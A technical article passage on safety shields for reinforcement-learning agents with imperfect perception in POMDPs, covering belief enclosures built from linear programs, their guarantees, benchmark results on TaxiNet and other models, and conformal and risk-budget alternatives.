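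The set of possible beliefs is an interval when there are two states, but its shape becomes complicated when there are more. A convex set of beliefs stays convex after the agent moves, but it may not after a sensor reading, because the update multiplies each state's probability by an uncertain number and then divides by the total. The new set's extreme points come from choosing the lower or upper end of that number's interval for each state, so with n states, each old extreme point can produce up to 2ⁿ new ones in a single step. With 16 states, that is 65,536.

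### Enclosing the beliefs with linear programs

Scarbro and Mangal therefore compute a belief enclosure, a simpler set that is certain to contain every possible belief. Theirs records a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. An earlier paper, *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019), also estimated the set of reachable beliefs, in order to check whether the probability of unsafe states stays below a limit. The new shield updates its enclosure after every action a and reading o:

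1. **Move.** For a belief b in the old enclosure, the probability of being in state s after the move is yₛ = Σₛ′ b(s′) · P(s′, a, s). This is linear in b.
2. **Weigh by the reading.** The unnormalised probability of s is uₛ = yₛ · wₛ, where wₛ is any value in the interval for Z(o | s). A linear program cannot contain a product of two unknowns, so the method replaces the equation with four linear inequalities, known as the McCormick envelope. They allow every correct product and some incorrect ones. If yₛ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and wₛ between 0.7 and 0.9, for example, the inequalities allow any uₛ from 0.39 to 0.41 at yₛ = 0.5 and wₛ = 0.8, where the exact product is 0.40.
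3. **Normalise.** The new belief is uₛ divided by the sum of all the u's. The Charnes–Cooper transformation rescales the unknowns so that this sum becomes a constant, which removes the division without changing the optimum.
4. **Find the new bounds.** For each state, one linear program finds the lowest possible new probability and another finds the highest.

To check an action, the shield solves one more linear program, which finds the smallest value of φₐ(b) over all beliefs b in the enclosure. It allows the action if this value is at least β. The enclosure contains every belief in the exact set and may contain others, so the shield may block some actions unnecessarily but never allows one that the exact set would rule out.

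Scarbro and Mangal work through an example with two states that never change. The belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the sensor returns o. The data put Z(o | 1) between 0.65 and 0.95. But they also put the probability of the only other reading between 0.10 and 0.30, which narrows the range to between 0.7 and 0.9. In the same way, Z(o | 2) lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The new belief in state 1 is lowest if the old belief and Z(o | 1) are as low as possible and Z(o | 2) is as high as possible:

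0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) = 0.28/0.52 ≈ 0.538.

The opposite choices give the highest value:

0.6 · 0.9 / (0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.2) = 0.54/0.62 ≈ 0.871.

If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield with threshold β = 0.6 blocks it, because 0.538 is below 0.6. A shield that tracked a single belief, using the midpoint of every range, would compute 0.727 and allow the action.

### What the guarantee requires

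The guarantee has two probabilities because both the data and the run are random. Let C be a set of safe states, and suppose that every action the MDP shield allows in C keeps the agent in C with probability at least γ. Scarbro and Mangal's theorem states that, with probability at least λ over the data, the agent stays in C for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. The theorem depends on several conditions:

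- The designer knows the transition probabilities exactly, and the model is finite.
- The data reflect the conditions in which the agent will operate, and the sensor's errors are independent once the state is known. If a camera mislabels a scene and then makes the same mistake on the next, nearly identical image, the second reading adds no information, but the shield counts it as confirmation.
- The agent starts in C.
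- The shield always allows at least one action.
- Leaving C is final, and the MDP shield allows nothing outside C.

The theorem does not list the last condition, but its guarantee can fail without it. Suppose β = 0.9 and γ = 1, and the agent leaves C on its first step in 10% of runs. The next action is unsafe in another 10%. The MDP shield would allow the action in the remaining 80% and in the 10% that have already left C. These add up to 0.9, so the action meets the threshold, but only 80% of runs have stayed in C throughout, less than the guaranteed 0.9² = 0.81. A designer can prevent this by treating any exit from C as a permanent failure.

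The bound weakens as the run gets longer. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, it guarantees a probability of only 0.358 over 20 steps. Guaranteeing 0.95 over the same 20 steps would require β to be about 0.9974.

### The corridor becomes a dead end

The shield still does not account for the agent's future uncertainty. In the corridor without a sign, the MDP shield allows entry whichever turn is safe, so entry has φₐ(b) = 1 and passes any threshold. Once the agent is inside, each turn has φₐ(b) = 0.5. If β is above 0.5, the shield blocks both turns and the agent is stuck.

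This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that some action is always allowed. With the threshold, the shield blocks a potentially fatal action, but only after the agent has given up its safe alternative. Getting stuck is harmless if the agent can stop, as a taxiing aircraft often can. A system that has to keep moving needs a fallback action, which the guarantee does not cover.

### Results on four case studies

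Scarbro and Mangal tested five shields on four models. In TaxiNet, an aircraft must follow the centre line of a taxiway using a camera, and the error rates come from a real vision network. CartPole involves balancing a pole on a moving cart. Obstacle and Refuel are navigation tasks from earlier shielding experiments, with artificial sensor noise. A trained controller originally solved Refuel almost perfectly, so the researchers hid the signals for a crash and an empty tank.

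The same kind of controller, a deep Q-network trained without a shield, proposed the actions in every test. If a shield blocked its choice, the agent took a random allowed action. The five shields were:

- **Latest reading:** a belief threshold that ignores earlier readings.
- **Belief support:** the zero-risk shield of Carr, Jansen and colleagues.
- **Single belief:** a belief threshold that treats the estimated error rates as exact.
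- **Sampled beliefs:** a threshold on the worst of up to 500 beliefs, which the program computes from randomly chosen error rates. It is faster than the enclosure but can miss the true worst case.
- **Enclosure:** the linear-programming method.

Each cell gives the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely, in that order. For shields with a threshold, the cell shows the results for the β that gave the fewest failures. The error rates in each run were chosen at random from their intervals.

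| Shield | TaxiNet, 16 states, 16 readings | Obstacle, 50 states, 3 readings | CartPole, 82 states, 82 readings | Refuel, 344 states, 29 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading | 8.5; 91.5; 0 | 1; 99; 0 | 1.5; 0; 98.5 | 0; 97.5; 2.5 |
| Belief support | 9; 91; 0 | 1; 99; 0 | 1.5; 0; 98.5 | too large |
| Single belief | 35.5; 15.5; 49 | 16; 52.5; 31.5 | 1.5; 0; 98.5 | 0; 84; 16 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5; 26.5; 47 | 8.5; 86; 5.5 | 0.5; 0; 99.5 | 0; 100; 0 |
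| Enclosure | 25.5; 21.5; 53 | 5.5; 80.5; 14 | too slow | too slow |

The enclosure helps most when the readings are ambiguous. In CartPole, a single reading nearly identifies the state, and all the shields that could run do equally well. In Obstacle, where 50 states share three readings, the enclosure reduces failures to 5.5%, compared with 16% for the single belief. But it leaves the agent stuck in four runs out of five. In TaxiNet, the belief-support shield finds no winning support because it treats a very unlikely state the same as a likely one.

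The belief-support shield should never fail if its model is correct. The researchers computed it from the estimated error rates, so a sensor reading that never occurred in the data for a state counts as impossible in that state. This probably explains at least some of the shield's failures.

The single belief is often the better choice for finishing as many runs as possible. With the most favourable thresholds, it finished 63% of TaxiNet runs and 42% of Obstacle runs, compared with 53% and 31% for the enclosure. On Refuel, the shield that uses only the latest reading did best, with 97% of runs finished, 3% failed and none stuck.

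These differences are less certain than they look in the table. With 200 runs per setting, the 95% confidence intervals for the TaxiNet failure rates of 25.5% and 35.5% overlap. Choosing the best of nine thresholds from the same runs also makes every shield look better than it is. In another TaxiNet experiment, with error rates chosen to cause failures, the enclosure failed in 27% of runs at its best setting and the single belief in 29.5%, but the single belief got stuck far less often. The comparison had no unshielded agent, so it does not show how much of the safety came from the controller.

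The theoretical bound was far below the observed safety rate. For the enclosure with β = 0.95, the bound was 0.358 on TaxiNet, where 66% of runs avoided failure, and 0.277 on Obstacle, where 94% did.

On TaxiNet, which has 16 states, a decision took 9.4 microseconds with the single belief, 21 milliseconds with sampled beliefs and 83 milliseconds with the enclosure. The enclosure therefore allows about 12 decisions per second on TaxiNet, but it was impractical for the 82 states of CartPole. Sampling was still possible on Refuel, where a decision took 384 milliseconds.

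### Prediction sets instead of beliefs

Conformal prediction can handle perception errors without tracking a belief. The designer uses held-out labelled images to calibrate a network that returns a set of states instead of a single guess. The set then contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This guarantee requires new images to be exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of situations.

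In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) allow an action only if the MDP shield allows it for every state in this set. They tested this shield on a simulated robot that follows a taxiway, with 5,500 camera images. A higher confidence level made failures rarer, but it also made the sets larger, so the shield more often had no action to allow.

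The paper proves a guarantee only for agents that see the state. Suppose every allowed action has a risk of at most λ when later actions are as safe as possible. Then the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided the agent never gets stuck. With λ = 0.1 and 20 steps, this bound is 0.88. For agents with imperfect perception, the intended guarantee is weaker. It covers only single actions and assumes perfect perception from the next step on, an assumption that fails in the corridor. The paper does not prove even this guarantee, because the shield changes which states the agent visits, so the calibration images no longer match what the agent sees.

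Scarbro and Mangal compared the two approaches on the simulated taxiway data. At 99.5% confidence, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At 95% confidence, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. The enclosure failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The single belief failed in 47% and got stuck in 15%, but it finished the most runs, 38%. The conformal shield uses only the current image, so it cannot rule out states that earlier images made unlikely.

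Engineers who work with continuous motion face the same trade-off. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) reports that filters that use a single estimated position tend to permit collisions as the error grows. Filters that require an action to be safe for every possible position become too cautious when it is unclear on which side to pass an obstacle. Two other methods adjust their caution during operation. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) adapts the size of the prediction sets to the robots' formation, since some formations are harder to see than others. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use a learned filter that takes over from the main controller earlier when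 its recent safety predictions have been wrong. They call the result a soft guarantee.

A vision network can also supply a belief directly. In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) train an image classifier to return a probability for each state and use these probabilities in the belief update. If the classifier is exact, the update gives the correct belief. Adjusting the update for the classifier's uncertainty made their planners more robust to corrupted images. A belief-threshold shield could use such beliefs, but the classifier doesn't provide the confidence intervals that the enclosure needs.

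### Shielding the belief MDP itself

All the shields above start from an MDP shield, so they assume that the agent will see the state later. A shield built on the belief MDP avoids this assumption because policies there can use only what the agent knows when it acts.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the total risk in finite MDPs with budgets like those of the robust MDP shield. In the belief MDP, an agent with budget q would propose an action a together with a new budget q_z for each observation z that could follow. The shield would accept the proposal if

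Σ_z Pr(z | b, a) · q_z ≤ q, and q_z ≥ U(b_z) for every z,

where b_z is the belief after observation z, and U is an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from a belief. The average budget never grows, and U is 1 in bad states, so the probability of ever entering one is at most the initial budget. This limits the risk of the whole run, however long it is.

The shield must also always have an action to allow, so U has to be inductive, meaning that at every belief b some action a satisfies Σ_z Pr(z | b, a) · U(b_z) ≤ U(b). Any finite-state controller provides such a bound. Let r(s, n) be the risk when the controller starts in node n and the hidden state is s, and set U(b) = minₙ Σₛ b(s) · r(s, n). If the agent takes the best node's action, the controller's average risk after the next observation is still U(b), and switching to a better node cannot raise it. PAYNT or SAYNT could search for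 such a controller. Since the lowest risk can be approximated to any precision in every POMDP, U can in principle be almost exact.

Such a shield would handle the corridor correctly. With a budget of 0.2, it blocks entry if there is no sign, since the lowest risk is then 0.5, but allows entry if a sign is right 85% of the time. In both cases the agent can still walk past.

The budget also limits the total risk across the ten pairs of doors. Suppose the total risk may be at most 0.05. If the robot opens the first door at a lead of two, it takes a risk of 0.0302, and its remaining budget after a success is (0.05 − 0.0302)/0.9698 ≈ 0.020. That is too little to open another door at a lead of two, so the shield requires a lead of at least three from then on. Listening carries no risk, so the robot always has an allowed action.

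No published shield appears to combine a risk budget with proved bounds on the belief MDP. The shields by Sheng and colleagues for the planner POMCP handle only zero-risk requirements. Scarbro and Mangal started from an MDP shield because computing a shield directly over beliefs scales poorly when the error rates are intervals. Exact error rates make the computation easier, and model checkers can already compute the required bounds for many small models.

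Several related systems have weaker guarantees. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) plans on the belief MDP with a limit on the probability of failure, but it estimates that probability with a neural network, which can underestimate it. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) guarantees safety only for the part of the belief tree that the planner has expanded so far. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds shields while the agent is running, using conformal regions for where pedestrians and other moving agents may go next.

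The closest working system comes from robotics. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) tests a filter for a car that sees a person near the road but does not know where that person is going, or whether they are walking or riding a Segway. The filter assigns a safety value to each combination of physical state and belief, so it accounts for what the car will learn as the person moves. It ignores any hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold, which makes it less cautious but unsafe if the belief is wrong. The simulated person had learned to move in ways that kept the car uncertain.

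A neural network approximates the safety value, so Hu certifies the filter by statistical testing. For example, if 688 simulated runs from random starting points produce no failure, the failure probability is below 1% with 99.9% confidence. This bound is an average over starting points, so some may be riskier, and it holds only if the simulation is accurate. By restricting the test to situations where the car's inference is reliable, Hu certified a larger safe region than a standard test did.

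### The limits of permissiveness

Even a perfect shield on the belief MDP would have to block some safe policies, unless the agent declares its budgets. The impossibility proof for MDP shields by Heck and colleagues also applies to POMDPs, because every MDP is a POMDP in which each state has its own observation, and the observation-based policies of that POMDP are exactly the policies of the MDP. Therefore, no general method can produce a shield that is both safe and maximally permissive for every POMDP.

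Individual POMDPs can still have a safe, maximally permissive shield. If the two rooms in the proof's example, each with a fatal action, look alike, the agent makes the same choice in both, and its total risk is the probability that it picks the fatal action. With a risk limit of 0.5, a shield that caps this probability at 0.5 is both safe and maximally permissive. The conflict arises only when the agent can tell the rooms apart.
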